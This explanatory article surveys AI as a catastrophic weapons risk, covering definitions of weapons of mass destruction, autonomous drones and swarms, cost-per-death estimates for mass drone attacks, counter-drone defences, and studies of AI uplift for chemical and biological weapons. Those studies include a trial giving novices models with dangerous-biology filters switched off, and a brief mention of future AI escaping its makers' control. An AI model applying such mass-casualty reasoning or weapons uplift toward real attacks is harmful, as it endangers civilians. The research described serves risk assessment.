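# AI weapons as a catastrophic risk, and who controls them

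## What counts as a weapon of mass destruction, and where does AI come in?

Some researchers, campaigners and technology executives rank weapons that use artificial intelligence (AI) with nuclear and chemical weapons among the gravest dangers in the world. Others think the comparison is exaggerated. A separate dispute, over who would command such weapons, reached American procurement in June 2026. That month, a presidential memorandum ordered an end to government contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, according to *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring.

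The phrase "weapon of mass destruction" (WMD) has a far wider meaning in American courts than in diplomacy, and people on both sides of the debate over the danger of AI weapons use it.

### Mass destruction in diplomacy and in court

The usual starting point for defining weapons of mass destruction is the definition that the UN's Commission for Conventional Armaments wrote in 1948 to identify the weapons outside its remit. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *New weapons of mass destruction; radiological weapons* (1990) reproduces it. The definition covers atomic explosives, weapons made from radioactive material, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and "any weapons developed in the future which have characteristics ..." to these.

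An AI weapon could enter the category through that last clause. The test is effect, so it makes no difference whether software or a person guides the weapon, only whether the weapon can destroy on the scale of the older ones. The trouble is that the older ones vary enormously. Kallenborn (2020), in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, a study for a US Air Force research centre, points to ricin, a toxin that killers have typically used against one person at a time. The Bulgarian dissident Georgi Markov died from a ricin pellet that an assassin fired from an umbrella. If ricin sets the bar, Kallenborn argues, then a handgun clears it and the term is useless. That seems too quick. The 1948 text compares what weapons are capable of, and an umbrella pellet is a poor guide to what chemical and biological weapons can do when someone releases them over a city. But the objection does show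 that the definition has no lower edge, and an AI weapon able to kill a few thousand people would fall exactly where the edge ought to be. (Kallenborn also dates the text to 1946 and credits the General Assembly; the UN's own yearbook has 1948 and the Commission.)

American criminal law sets the bar much lower. The U.S. Code's *Use of weapons of mass destruction* (2020) covers chemical, biological and radiological weapons and also "any destructive device". The Code elsewhere defines such a device as a bomb, a grenade, a mine, a rocket with more than four ounces of propellant, a missile with more than a quarter of an ounce of explosive, or something similar. A hobby drone with one grenade strapped to it would qualify. Anyone who uses such a weapon without lawful authority against people in the United States can go to prison for life, and can face execution if somebody dies. The statute works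 well enough for prosecuting bombers, but a "weapon of mass destruction" charge doesn't indicate the scale of an attack and may concern a pipe bomb.

The confusion extends to the rest of the American government. Kallenborn cites a survey by the researcher Seth Carus, who found 20 official definitions, and sorts them into definitions by type of weapon and definitions by effect. A definition by type gives no basis for deciding whether a new weapon belongs on the list. A definition by effect alone would include the airliners of September 11, 2001, and even chemical plants, since an attack on a plant could release lethal gas. Kallenborn concludes that armed drone swarms that pick their own targets are WMDs, partly because they could not reliably tell civilians from soldiers.

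Classifying a drone swarm as a weapon of mass destruction would bring it under the Seabed Treaty and the Outer Space Treaty, which forbid states to station such weapons on the ocean floor or on celestial bodies but do not define them. The label may also shift public opinion. In a 2012 *Washington Post* poll that Kallenborn cites, 17 percent of Americans supported US military involvement in the Syrian civil war, and 63 percent supported it if Syria used chemical weapons against its people. But the poll asked about chemical weapons by name, so it does not show that the public would react the same way to a drone attack because an official had called the drones weapons of mass destruction.

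### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. The definition depends on what the weapon does, so it would exclude a remote-controlled robot soldier but might include a plain-looking box of sensors and explosive.

*Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law*, by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, describes how an autonomous weapon strikes a target. After a person switches the weapon on, its software compares sensor data from the surroundings with a general "target profile", such as the shape and heat of a tank. A match triggers the strike. The person has chosen a kind of target and perhaps an area, but does not know which tank the weapon will hit, or exactly when and where. In a later position paper, the ICRC (2026) gives this loss of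 human judgment as a reason for new binding rules.

The US military also classifies these weapons by what the operator still does. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, describes the categories in the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only a target or specific group of targets that a person has selected, as many guided missiles do. A human-supervised weapon attacks on its own while an operator watches and can stop it. A fully autonomous weapon needs no operator to intervene after it is activated.

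Most military drones are none of these, because a person flies them remotely and decides when to strike. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes a typical Ukrainian or Russian mission with small explosive drones. Each drone has its own pilot, while other people watch the sensor feeds, prepare the explosive and give the order to attack, so it takes three to six people for one drone to hit one target. Autonomy also doesn't require AI in the modern sense. Dozens of navies have for years defended their ships with guns that automatically fire on incoming missiles (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, 2023).

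Software that recommends targets is hard to classify as a weapon because it fires nothing. It analyzes images and signals and proposes what to hit, and a person chooses the target. Such software is common. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers a congressional watchdog's review of ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. The ten included tools to identify targets, process surveillance and improve tactical decisions. Three of the ten officials surveyed did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project once it was in service.

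Such software is not an autonomous weapon so long as a person really selects the target. CSIS wants the Pentagon to redraw this line. It argues that the decision to kill is moving from the drone to the program that gathers the sensor feeds, assigns targets and directs the drones, so any program able to select and engage targets without an operator should count as a weapon in its own right. This proposal follows fairly directly from a definition that already rests on function. It would still leave out a program that only draws up a list for someone to approve. In practice, though, an officer who accepts a machine's list in a few seconds has formally chosen the targets but may have decided little. States disagree about how much human control is enough and have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons. UN talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) will run for at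 least two more years, A News reported in November 2026.

It is also unclear whether anyone has such weapons on the battlefield, apart from ships' guns. CSIS states that nobody has fielded a drone that is autonomous from start to finish, but says a little later that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service did not think such weapons were yet in widespread development. The question is hard to settle partly because an observer cannot tell from the wreckage whether a person approved the strike.

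A drone swarm consists of many drones that coordinate with one another toward a shared objective, each changing its behaviour in response to messages from the others. Kallenborn contrasts this with drones "en masse", where people coordinate everything, live or by programming the drones beforehand. Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, according to CSIS, but with one pilot per drone, most are used en masse and very few in swarms. A swarm is not an autonomous weapon if a person chooses its targets, though Kallenborn doubts that anyone could run a truly huge swarm that way.

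### Global catastrophic and existential risk

A weapon can meet the UN definition and still threaten only one city. Researchers use the term "global catastrophic risk" for a risk of mass death across several regions of the world, but they have not agreed on how many deaths it takes. Maas and colleagues cite an early definition by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, under which an event that killed 10 million people or caused 10 trillion dollars of economic damage would qualify, but one that killed 10,000 people, such as a major earthquake, might not.

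There is no settled threshold between those markers, and Maas and colleagues set their own there. To meet it, an event or a series of directly connected events must kill at least one million people, across at least several regions, within a span of minutes to several years. A nerve gas attack that killed 50,000 people in one capital would fall short, and so would a war that killed two million people inside a single country. The choice of number hardly matters for an asteroid or a full nuclear exchange, but it matters for military AI. Maas and colleagues point out that many of the imaginable AI disasters would kill hundreds of thousands or a few million people, so whether they count depends on the threshold chosen.

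An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. A war that killed a billion people would be a catastrophe by any definition, but it would not be existential if the survivors rebuilt. A worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever remove might count as a permanent collapse even if it caused comparatively few deaths. Maas and colleagues note that the field has not agreed on where global catastrophe ends and existential risk begins. They also set aside most writing about AI and extinction, which concerns future systems with general abilities that escape their makers' control, usually outside the military. They add that a general system of that kind in military hands would call for particular caution.

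### Four routes from AI to catastrophe

AI could contribute to a catastrophe in four ways. It could be built into weapons, help people make poisons and pathogens, be used in nuclear decisions, or replace soldiers. The first three mainly affect how many people could die, and the fourth mainly affects who rules.

AI inside the weapon matters because it removes the need for operators, who are scarce. At the staffing that CSIS describes, 10,000 simultaneous drone strikes would occupy between 30,000 and 60,000 people. If the drones find their own targets, the limit becomes how many drones someone can build and bring within range. Kallenborn quotes Stuart Russell, the computer scientist behind *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 film about swarms of tiny assassin drones, as saying "you can launch as many as you want." But Maas and colleagues judge autonomous weapons unlikely to cause a global catastrophe in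 the near term, given production capacity and cost. They made that judgment in 2023, before drone use reached its present volume in Ukraine, and they were addressing a different question from Kallenborn's, since a swarm could deserve the WMD label long before it could kill a million people.

AI could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, even though the finished weapon would contain no AI. Making one takes knowledge, materials and practical skill, and an AI system might supply some of the knowledge or help when an attempt goes wrong. The relevant measure is uplift, which is how much the system raises a person's chance of completing the harmful task compared with textbooks, search engines and other available tools. Uplift may be small even when the system answers every question correctly, if the information was easy to find anyway or the main obstacle is laboratory skill. People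 worry about even modest uplift because an infectious disease, unlike a poison, can keep spreading without the attacker making more of it, so a small group could in principle do damage far out of proportion to its size.

AI adds no destructive power to existing nuclear warheads, but it could change the chance that someone launches them. Since the Cold War, militaries have been interested in automating nuclear command and control, meaning the people, sensors, communications and rules through which a state detects an attack and orders a launch. An automated warning system might report an attack that is not happening, and a commander might have less time to question the report. AI that helped one state find another's hidden missiles could also make the second state fear losing them and fire early. Any of these could lead to a nuclear war that nobody wanted. Maas and colleagues outline six scenarios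 in which AI used in, around or against nuclear weapons makes escalation more likely, and they rate the potential for global catastrophe as significantly higher here than for autonomous weapons. Because the scenarios are hypothetical, they cannot be used to estimate how often such a war would start.

For as long as there have been armies, rulers have needed soldiers' cooperation to use force, and replacing soldiers with machines would change that. A president who wants to fire on a crowd or ignore a lost election needs many people to go along, and they can refuse, stall, desert or warn the other side. Machines that select and attack targets do none of that unless someone has built them to, so whoever controls the command software could use force with the consent of a handful of people. The result would be a concentration of power, a shift of control over force or government to a small group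 that others can no longer check. It might happen with very little killing, since a population that expects to lose may not fight. The small group need not be a government. CSIS wants the United States to build autonomous forces faster, but it insists that the military must own the software that directs them, arguing that a private company can no more hold a capability this important than it could hold the nuclear arsenal.

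## Could autonomous weapons kill on the scale of nuclear or chemical weapons?

Killing twice as many people with rifles takes roughly twice as many soldiers. But a few people can destroy a city with a nuclear weapon, and some researchers think autonomous weapons could also let a few people kill very large numbers. Russell, Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark argued this in a 2018 essay, excerpted in the blog post *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018). Since nobody has to supervise each weapon, they wrote, "essentially unlimited numbers can be launched by a small number of people", which they called an inescapable consequence of autonomy.

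Autonomous weapons need no operators, but that doesn't necessarily let them kill on the scale of nuclear or chemical weapons. Somebody still has to build them, pay for them, bring them within range and get them past the other side's defences.

The atomic bombs killed at least 140,000 people in Hiroshima and 74,000 in Nagasaki, according to figures used by Maas and colleagues, and Kallenborn puts deaths from gas in the First World War at about 90,000. A drone attack that killed 100,000 people would therefore be on the scale of these older weapons of mass destruction, but that would still be a small fraction of the number a modern nuclear arsenal could kill.

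### Kallenborn's case for the label

Kallenborn identifies three reasons for separating weapons of mass destruction from other weapons. These weapons do far more harm, they kill civilians and soldiers alike, and they kill in unusual ways, through disease, poison or radiation. Kallenborn then checks whether each reason applies to drone swarms.

Harm is the easiest to show, because a swarm can pass any threshold for mass casualties if enough drones are added. In a shorter version for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Kallenborn points to Intel's drone displays, which grew from 100 drones in 2016 to 2,018 in 2018, and says that the same number carrying bombs could certainly cause mass casualties. The comparison is generous to his argument, since nobody was shooting at the display drones.

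Kallenborn counts a drone swarm as indiscriminate only if it is armed and chooses its own targets. To discriminate, its software would have to tell a rifle from a rake, and a soldier with a rifle from a farmer with one or a soldier too badly hurt to fight. In 2012 the roboticist Noel Sharkey expected that machines might manage this within 50 years, but only in narrow circumstances. Ronald Arkin, another roboticist, thinks they could eventually do better than people, partly because a robot feels no fear and can take the risk of holding its fire. Kallenborn sides with Sharkey for the near term. But this is an odd test, because if the software improved as Arkin hopes, the swarm would have a much weaker claim to be a weapon of mass destruction, yet would be just as able to massacre civilians if its owner told it to.

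Swarms fail the remaining test, because a drone's bomb kills the way any other bomb does. In practice, many ordinary weapons can also stop drones. Kallenborn cites a count by the drone research centre at Bard College of 537 counter-drone systems on the market, while almost nothing protects a city from a nuclear warhead. Kallenborn therefore considers swarms effective for mass killing of unprotected people but poor as strategic deterrents, meaning weapons that prevent an attack by threatening terrible retaliation. That threat has to be reliable, and a government can't be sure how many of its drones would get through.

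Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, takes nearly the opposite view and expects some states without nuclear weapons to want swarms as deterrents. Choussat argues that a swarm would threaten a city more reliably than chemical weapons and, unlike a biological weapon, would stay where its owner sent it. The two disagree mainly about how well defences would work.

### The cost of killing 100,000 people

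Aguirre, a physicist who helped found the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group that released *Slaughterbots*, has put a price on a mass attack. Maas and colleagues report the estimate. It amounts to a short formula:

cost per death = unit cost × delivery factor ÷ success rate

Aguirre supposes mass production could cut the price of a small autonomous drone to $100, doubles that to cover delivery, and assumes half the drones kill someone. That gives $100 × 2 ÷ 0.5, or $400 per death, and $40 million for 100,000 deaths.

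Nobody sells such a drone for $100. Four years of war in Ukraine have produced better numbers. Choussat uses a price of $500 for the small explosive drones that now dominate the fighting, and says that 75 percent of some types never reach their targets. These are mostly first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers through the drone's camera. The $500 price looks about right. In January 2026 Novyny.LIVE's *110 миллиардов на дроны* reported that Ukraine's defence ministry aimed to contract for 4.5 million FPV drones and to spend more than 110 billion hryvnias, roughly $2.5 billion, on drones of every kind. If all that money went on FPVs, each would cost about $560, but some must pay for larger, more expensive drones.

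If Aguirre's doubling for delivery stays and the other two numbers change, the cost per death rises tenfold.

| | Aguirre's estimate | With Choussat's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Price of one drone | $100 | $500 |
| Delivery factor | 2 | 2 |
| Share of drones that succeed | 50% | 25% |
| Cost per death | $400 | $4,000 |
| Drones needed for 100,000 deaths | 200,000 | 400,000 |
| Cost of 100,000 deaths | $40 million | $400 million |
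| Cost of one million deaths | $400 million | $4 billion |

The right-hand column still counts every drone that arrives as a death, but most drone hits in Ukraine don't kill anyone. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said his drone units flew nearly 357,000 missions in April 2026 and struck more than 160,700 verified targets, according to *Russia is rapidly ramping up production of FPV drones*, from the Ukrainian outlet Censor.NET. About 45 percent of missions therefore ended in a hit. Novyny.LIVE's *Сырский* adds President Volodymyr Zelensky's figure for the same month, more than 35,000 Russians killed or badly wounded by all weapons. Even if drones caused every one of those casualties, Ukraine needed about ten missions and between four and five hits for each.

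That ratio is rough. Both numbers come from one side in a war, some missions were presumably for reconnaissance or supply, and many of the hits must have been on vehicles and guns. But at ten $500 drones per casualty, with the same doubling for delivery, the cost is $10,000 for each person killed or badly wounded. The cost per death would be higher.

The numbers could move the other way in an attack on civilians. Some types of drone fail three quarters of the time at the front because it has many jammers, guns and nets, and because soldiers dig in and spread out. A city at peace has little of that protection, so a much larger share of drones might get through in a surprise attack. This advantage would shrink once people took shelter and the authorities reacted, but the formula assigns the same cost to every death.

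The formula also omits the cost of autonomy. Choussat's $500 buys a drone with a human pilot, and the add-on that lets such a drone finish its attack after losing contact costs about another $500. Choussat thinks fully autonomous searching might cost a similar amount, which alone would double the $4,000 to $8,000. Mass production would bring the price back down, but nobody can know yet by how much. The delivery factor is the weakest number. Aguirre doubles the price to cover delivery, and it is hard to see why moving hundreds of thousands of short-range aircraft to a distant city should cost exactly as much as building them.

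With these corrections, each death would cost between several hundred dollars and a little over $10,000, so killing 100,000 people would cost between $40 million and a little over $1 billion. Any large military could afford that, so cost would not stop a state from attempting an attack on the scale of Hiroshima, though it might well stop a terrorist group.

Maas and colleagues doubt that a state would choose drones for mass killing, because governments have other ways to kill large numbers of people. They cite estimates of $18 million to $53 million for a North Korean nuclear warhead. If one warhead killed 100,000 people, it would cost $180 to $530 per death, not counting the missile or the decades of work behind the programme. Aguirre's drones would match that price, and Choussat's would cost at least seven times as much. Maas and colleagues also cite a 1969 UN study that put the cost of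 a civilian casualty at about $800 with nuclear weapons and $600 with chemical ones, figures they warn are badly out of date. Prices have risen roughly ninefold since then, so drones would look competitive in today's money.

Maas and colleagues conclude that drone swarms are probably somewhat less cost-effective than existing weapons of mass destruction, but not dramatically so. This seems a good reason for a state that already has nuclear weapons not to build swarms. As they acknowledge, it is a weaker reason for a state without nuclear weapons, because drones need no uranium or plutonium and their parts are widely sold.

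### Old forecasts and the drone war

The objection that industry could not make enough drones looked much stronger when Maas and colleagues raised it. They relied on a 2019 forecast by the defence publisher Jane's that the world would buy just over 80,000 surveillance drones and 2,000 attack drones in the following decade. An attack that killed a million people, their threshold for a global catastrophe, would need far more. They also noted that people had bought about five million consumer drones in 2020, and that if the factories making them all switched to weapons, they might produce enough.

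TechRadar's *"More than any other country in the world"* reported that independent analysts estimate Ukraine built about four million drones in 2025, including naval ones, and expect it to build five to six million in 2026. At the 2025 rate, Ukraine builds as many drones in five hours as the number of attack drones Jane's expected the world's armies to buy in ten years. Jane's was probably counting large aircraft, so its main error was leaving out smaller drones, not misjudging the market. Still, its forecast can't be used as a limit on how many drones industry can build.

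Ukrainian officials give higher figures. In January 2026 RBC-Ukraine's *Мільйони дронів за рік* (2026) reported a deputy defence minister's plan to build more than seven million drones that year. The National Security and Defense Council claimed that more than 160 companies could together build more than eight million FPV drones alone a year, according to *Ukraine is capable of producing 8 million FPV drones per year* (2026). But output may fall short of capacity. In 24 Kanal's *Украина планирует произвести 7 миллионов дронов в 2026 году* (2026), a Ukrainian major said that the factories could build seven million but that nobody yet knew whether the country could pay for them.

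At least some of the money seems to have come. According to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026), deliveries through the defence ministry's procurement agency were almost 3.7 times the previous year's level by October. National production can hardly have grown as fast as the headline suggests, since Ukraine would then be on course for nearly 15 million drones. More likely, the agency now buys a larger share of what the factories make. Yegor Firsov, a serviceman and former member of parliament, has put the year's planned FPV production at eight to nine million, according to UA.NEWS's *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026).

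Estimates for Russia are even further apart. Syrskyi says Russia plans to build 7.3 million FPV drones in 2026. TechRadar's *L'Ukraine affiche une ambition gigantesque et veut devenir le premier fabricant mondial* gives 1.2 to 1.8 million drones a year, also citing Ukrainian intelligence. The two figures may cover different periods or types of drone, and a commander asking allies for help has some reason to prefer the higher one.

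Even by the lowest estimates, Ukraine and Russia together produce more than six million drones a year, five million in Ukraine and 1.2 million in Russia. At Choussat's loss rate, an attack would need four million drones to kill a million people, which is within that total. At the April ratio of ten missions per casualty, it would need ten million, which is more than the low estimate for the two countries but less than the high one of about 16 million. Maas and colleagues had acknowledged that a state preparing for war with a military equal might raise production quickly, and that this could change their assessment.

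Maas and colleagues' argument about delivery has held up better. FPV drones kill people near the front because that is as far as they can fly, and Russia and Ukraine use them up almost as fast as they build them. A state planning mass murder abroad would have to stockpile millions of drones and then move them within range. To be a global catastrophe by Maas and colleagues' definition, the attack would also have to reach several regions of the world. They think it unlikely that a terrorist group could prepare such a large attack unnoticed. The exceptions they leave open are drones carrying chemical or biological agents, where the agent would cause most of the deaths, and genocide or mass repression inside a country. Kallenborn also worries about genocide. It is probably the easier route to a very high death toll, because a government attacking people on its own territory doesn't have to move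 drones abroad and has no deadline.

### Could drones kill everyone?

Turchin's *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* estimates the cost of killing everyone on Earth with drones. It assumes ten billion people, one drone for each of them, and that every drone kills its target. At $30 each, the price of the cheapest small camera drone in 2018, the drones would cost $300 billion. Turchin guesses that no superpower would pay more than $100 billion for such a weapon, so each drone would have to cost $10 or less.

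Turchin uses this kind of reasoning to derive four conditions for autonomous weapons to become a global catastrophic risk. Drones would have to cost less than about $1 each, and defences would have to lag behind. The great powers would have to adopt swarms as strategic weapons for use against civilians. Finally, drone armies would have to come before artificial general intelligence, a system able to do most of what people can do.

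The price condition is far from being met. Turchin expected mass production to cut the price of a drone to about $1.30, based on a market forecast of 67 million consumer drones sold in 2021, with sales doubling every two years. Maas and colleagues give a figure of five million for 2020, which makes that forecast look far too high, and the drones that kill people in Ukraine cost hundreds of dollars. At $4,000 per death, killing ten billion people would cost $40 trillion, or 400 times what Turchin thinks a superpower would spend.

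Turchin put the chance that drone swarms would cause human extinction at about 1 percent, a judgment not based on any calculation. He thought it much more likely that drones would add to the damage in a world war also fought with nuclear and biological weapons. Drone attacks might then kill some of the people who survived the other weapons, and civilization might fail to recover.

But drones would need to cost $1 only in the calculation for killing everyone. Killing a million people for $4 billion doesn't require drones that cheap, so the failure of Turchin's lowest price forecasts is very little evidence about whether a swarm could kill a city's population. The condition about military posture is harder to check, because a state could keep such a plan secret. The remaining issue is defences, but first we need to consider whether drones can operate without pilots yet.

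### How much of this is autonomous?

People fly most of the drones counted in the production figures above. If every drone needs a pilot, killing still scales with the number of pilots, and Russell and his co-authors' argument has not yet been borne out on the battlefield.

Maas and colleagues cite a 2017 survey that found 49 weapon systems already in service that could attack targets without an operator. A 2021 UN report suggested that a Turkish-made drone, the Kargu-2, had attacked retreating soldiers in Libya fully autonomously. In May 2021, Israel used a drone swarm in Gaza to find, identify and strike targets. These attacks were small, and there is little public information about how much of them people controlled. In an American test, 103 drones released from aircraft coordinated their own movements, but they carried no weapons.

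The war in Ukraine has led to wide use of partly autonomous weapons. According to Choussat, pilots still fly most small drones by radio or cable, and AI takes over only for the last part of the attack. The Kyiv Independent reports that Britain has signed a deal with Ukraine for battlefield data to help develop AI drone swarms, so both governments evidently think the swarms are still some way off.

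Choussat attributes the delay in fielding autonomous weapons to the demands of war, where a drone must avoid its own side, see through decoys and damage armoured vehicles. Choussat argues that an attacker who did not care whom the drones killed would need much less capable software, so these difficulties would do little to prevent a massacre. Choussat believes the remaining obstacles are mostly ethics and military spending priorities. This reasoning is plausible, but the evidence consists of separate demonstrations of navigation, tracking and cheap hardware. Nobody has shown them working together in thousands of armed drones. Choussat suggests that cheap swarms could be available to everyone in 5, 10 or 15 years, but does not claim to know which.

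### The argument over defences

The 2018 essay by Russell and his co-authors replied to Paul Scharre, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). In CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), Scharre called the film "very much science fiction" and said it failed as an argument for a ban. He agreed that the technology existed, and even that terrorists already had access to it. But he thought the film depended on assuming that governments would mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction, that there would be no effective defence, that governments could not keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists, and that terrorists could organize large coordinated attacks. He considered these assumptions questionable at best and in some cases "completely fanciful" (quoted in Mind Matters, 2018).

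In Turchin's summary, Russell and his co-authors replied that states may well have reasons to build large drone armies, that drones are not easy to defend against, and that terrorists could get enough of them for a coordinated attack. On mass production, they pointed to the Switchblade, an American anti-personnel drone that factories were already producing. It was a poor example, since the Switchblade weighs 2.7 kilograms by Turchin's figures, far more than the palm-sized drones in the film.

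The war in Ukraine has since proved Russell's side right about mass production, with Ukraine and Russia building millions of drones. But they build them to fight each other's armies, not as weapons of mass destruction, and the drones are bigger than Scharre's "micro-drones".

Scharre was right that armies would defend themselves against drones, and their defences have worked better than the film suggests. Kallenborn lists the ones Scharre had in mind, including lasers, machine guns, high-powered microwaves, jamming, hacking, nets and other drones. Several of these are now routine. Choussat, who is pessimistic about defence, still reports that jamming has been the most important protection against drones throughout the war in Ukraine, that nets cover miles of road there, and that only one drone in four of some types gets through.

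Even so, drones cause most of the casualties. Ukraine's security council attributes about 60 percent of Russian losses to FPV drones, and Choussat puts the share of all casualties from drones at 80 percent. Defences that stop three in four drones still let through one million of every four million launched. The two sides of the 2018 debate were partly arguing different points. Scharre argued that some defence could work, Russell and his co-authors argued that defence would be hard, and the war supports both claims.

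The greater worry for the defender is that jamming would be less effective against autonomous drones. Jamming cuts the link between a drone and its pilot or blocks satellite navigation, and a drone that makes its own decisions on board has no link to a pilot. Kallenborn noticed in 2020 that even consumer drones were starting to fly without one. The 75 percent success rate for today's defences in the cost formula comes from a war in which jamming is the most useful defence, and full autonomy would weaken jamming more than any other defence.

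Defenders would then have to destroy drones physically, which can cost more than the drones do. The United States has been spending millions of dollars to shoot down Iranian drones with five-figure prices, Choussat notes. Cheap interceptor drones may fix this, and Ukraine now builds them in large numbers. It reported downing 3,500 drones in May 2026, but Syrskyi expected Russia to respond by raising the share of faster, jet-powered drones in its strikes to half (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Russia to Double Jet Drone Strikes to 50%*). By September, Zelensky said captured Russian documents showed a plan to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones and loitering munitions the next year (Fratsyvir, 2026, *Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones, loitering munitions*). Neither side keeps an advantage for long, so this record is a poor basis for predicting which will be ahead in ten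 years.

A city is harder to protect than a front line. Choussat argues that nets and electronic weapons can protect particular places if they are installed before an attack, but cannot cover a whole residential area. Russia's experience supports this. Syrskyi says that Russia has been hurrying to form 4 regiments, 24 battalions and 162 batteries that were not in its approved plans, to counter Ukrainian drones and strengthen the defences around Moscow. In June 2025 a Ukrainian operation still severely damaged dozens of aircraft at a Russian airbase, according to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Moving Targets*, a study of what the war implies for drone terrorism.

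A state carried out that operation. The record of armed groups gives Scharre's doubts about terrorists more support, though not much. Kallenborn reports that the Islamic State carried out more than 100 drone attacks in a single month during the battle for Mosul. In January 2018, rebels in Syria sent a group of home-made drones against Russian bases. Kallenborn counts 13 drones in one place and ten in another, while Turchin counts 31. Russia said it had stopped them all, while the rebels claimed to have destroyed a missile launcher worth $400 million. Nobody has confirmed either claim. These groups have used several orders of magnitude fewer drones than the hundreds of thousands in Aguirre's calculation, and an armed group would struggle to buy that many unless a state or a black market supplied them.

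Governments could work on defences before they know who is right. Nicholas Weaver, a computer security researcher who also develops low-cost drones, argued in the online journal Lawfare that stopping such drones is a hard research problem, and that governments should fund the work early so that factories can produce the equipment quickly when a country needs it. Ukraine and Russia did much of that work after the attacks had started, when their armies were already deployed and they could tell from the front line where to put anti-drone nets.

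## Does AI make chemical and biological weapons easier to build?

An armed group would struggle to buy the hundreds of thousands of drones needed for a massacre on the scale of Hiroshima. It would need far less of a poison or a pathogen, and much of the science is public. Yet few groups have ever tried to kill large numbers of people this way, and those that tried mostly failed. Whether AI makes such an attack more likely depends on why they failed.

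### Why attacks have been rare

Hardly anyone wants to commit mass murder, and the people who do are rarely able to. That is the explanation David Manheim, who founded a research group on long-term risks, gives in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* An attacker has to get past several separate barriers: knowing what to make and how, obtaining the materials, having the practical skill to make it work, producing enough of it, and delivering it to the victims. Failing at any one of them is enough to fail altogether, so the chances multiply:

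chance of success = knowledge × materials × skill × production × delivery

Suppose, for illustration, that a group has a one in ten chance of getting past each of five barriers. Its overall chance of success is then 1 in 100,000. An AI system that removed the knowledge barrier completely would raise that to 10 in 100,000, while one that only doubled the chance at every barrier would raise it to 32 in 100,000. So useful help at every stage matters more than brilliant answers about one of them.

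The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo got further than most, with resources that few terrorists have. By the early 1990s it had thousands of members, including trained scientists, and assets estimated at hundreds of millions of dollars. It built its own chemical plant and planned to produce tens of tonnes of the nerve agent sarin. In June 1994 it released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, killing eight people. In March 1995 it attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin, killing 13 and sending thousands to hospital. The group had hoped to kill far more people, but its sarin was impure and its method of spreading it was crude. Its attempts to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin apparently hurt nobody.

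Aum Shinrikyo had the recipe, the money and the intent, and it still fell short in producing and delivering its weapons. This is the best historical reason to doubt that information alone is dangerous. But Aum had no knowledgeable adviser, who might have caught some of the mistakes behind its failures. People who worry about AI think a chatbot could fill that role.

### The 40,000 molecules

The best-known demonstration of AI's potential for harm predates ChatGPT. In 2022, scientists at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, reported that they had changed a drug-discovery model to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. It proposed about 40,000 in under six hours. The number was still in the headline of MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), a Japanese article about AI and biological weapons, although any weapon made from these molecules would be chemical.

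The model only predicted that the new molecules would be toxic. The scientists didn't make any of them, so the demonstration did not show that the molecules were as poisonous as predicted, that anyone could produce them, or that they would survive long enough outside a laboratory to hurt people. Finding a deadlier molecule is also the least important barrier to building a chemical weapon, and Aum did not need one deadlier than sarin.

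Design tools have improved since then. In August 2026, Stanford University and the Arc Institute announced that AI had helped them compose complete genomes, and 16 of the designs became working viruses, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The viruses infect only bacteria, but the scientists built and tested the designs, a step missing in 2022. They were experts with good laboratories, so their success is weak evidence of what a beginner could do.

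### Trials with novices

Chatbots could help with more of the barriers than design tools can, because they answer follow-up questions and can suggest why an experiment went wrong. Researchers have measured how much AI helps by giving novices a task, letting only some of them use it, and comparing the results.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Some could use the leading large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots) of mid-2025, and the others had only the internet. The tasks ranged from hard questions to longer problems, with up to 13 hours for the most demanding. Participants with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with a plausible range of 2.6 to 6.9. The researchers also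 had scores from experts working without AI on four of the tests, and the novices with AI beat the experts on three.

The comparison with experts probably favors the novices, who had ample time, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices could have gotten more out of the models.

Laboratory work is a much harder test. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-week randomized trial run for the non-profit Active Site. The trial recruited 153 people around Boston with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. All of them had a fully equipped laboratory and internet access, and 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters against dangerous biology switched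 off. Participants worked alone, using a harmless virus, on tasks that stand in for the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

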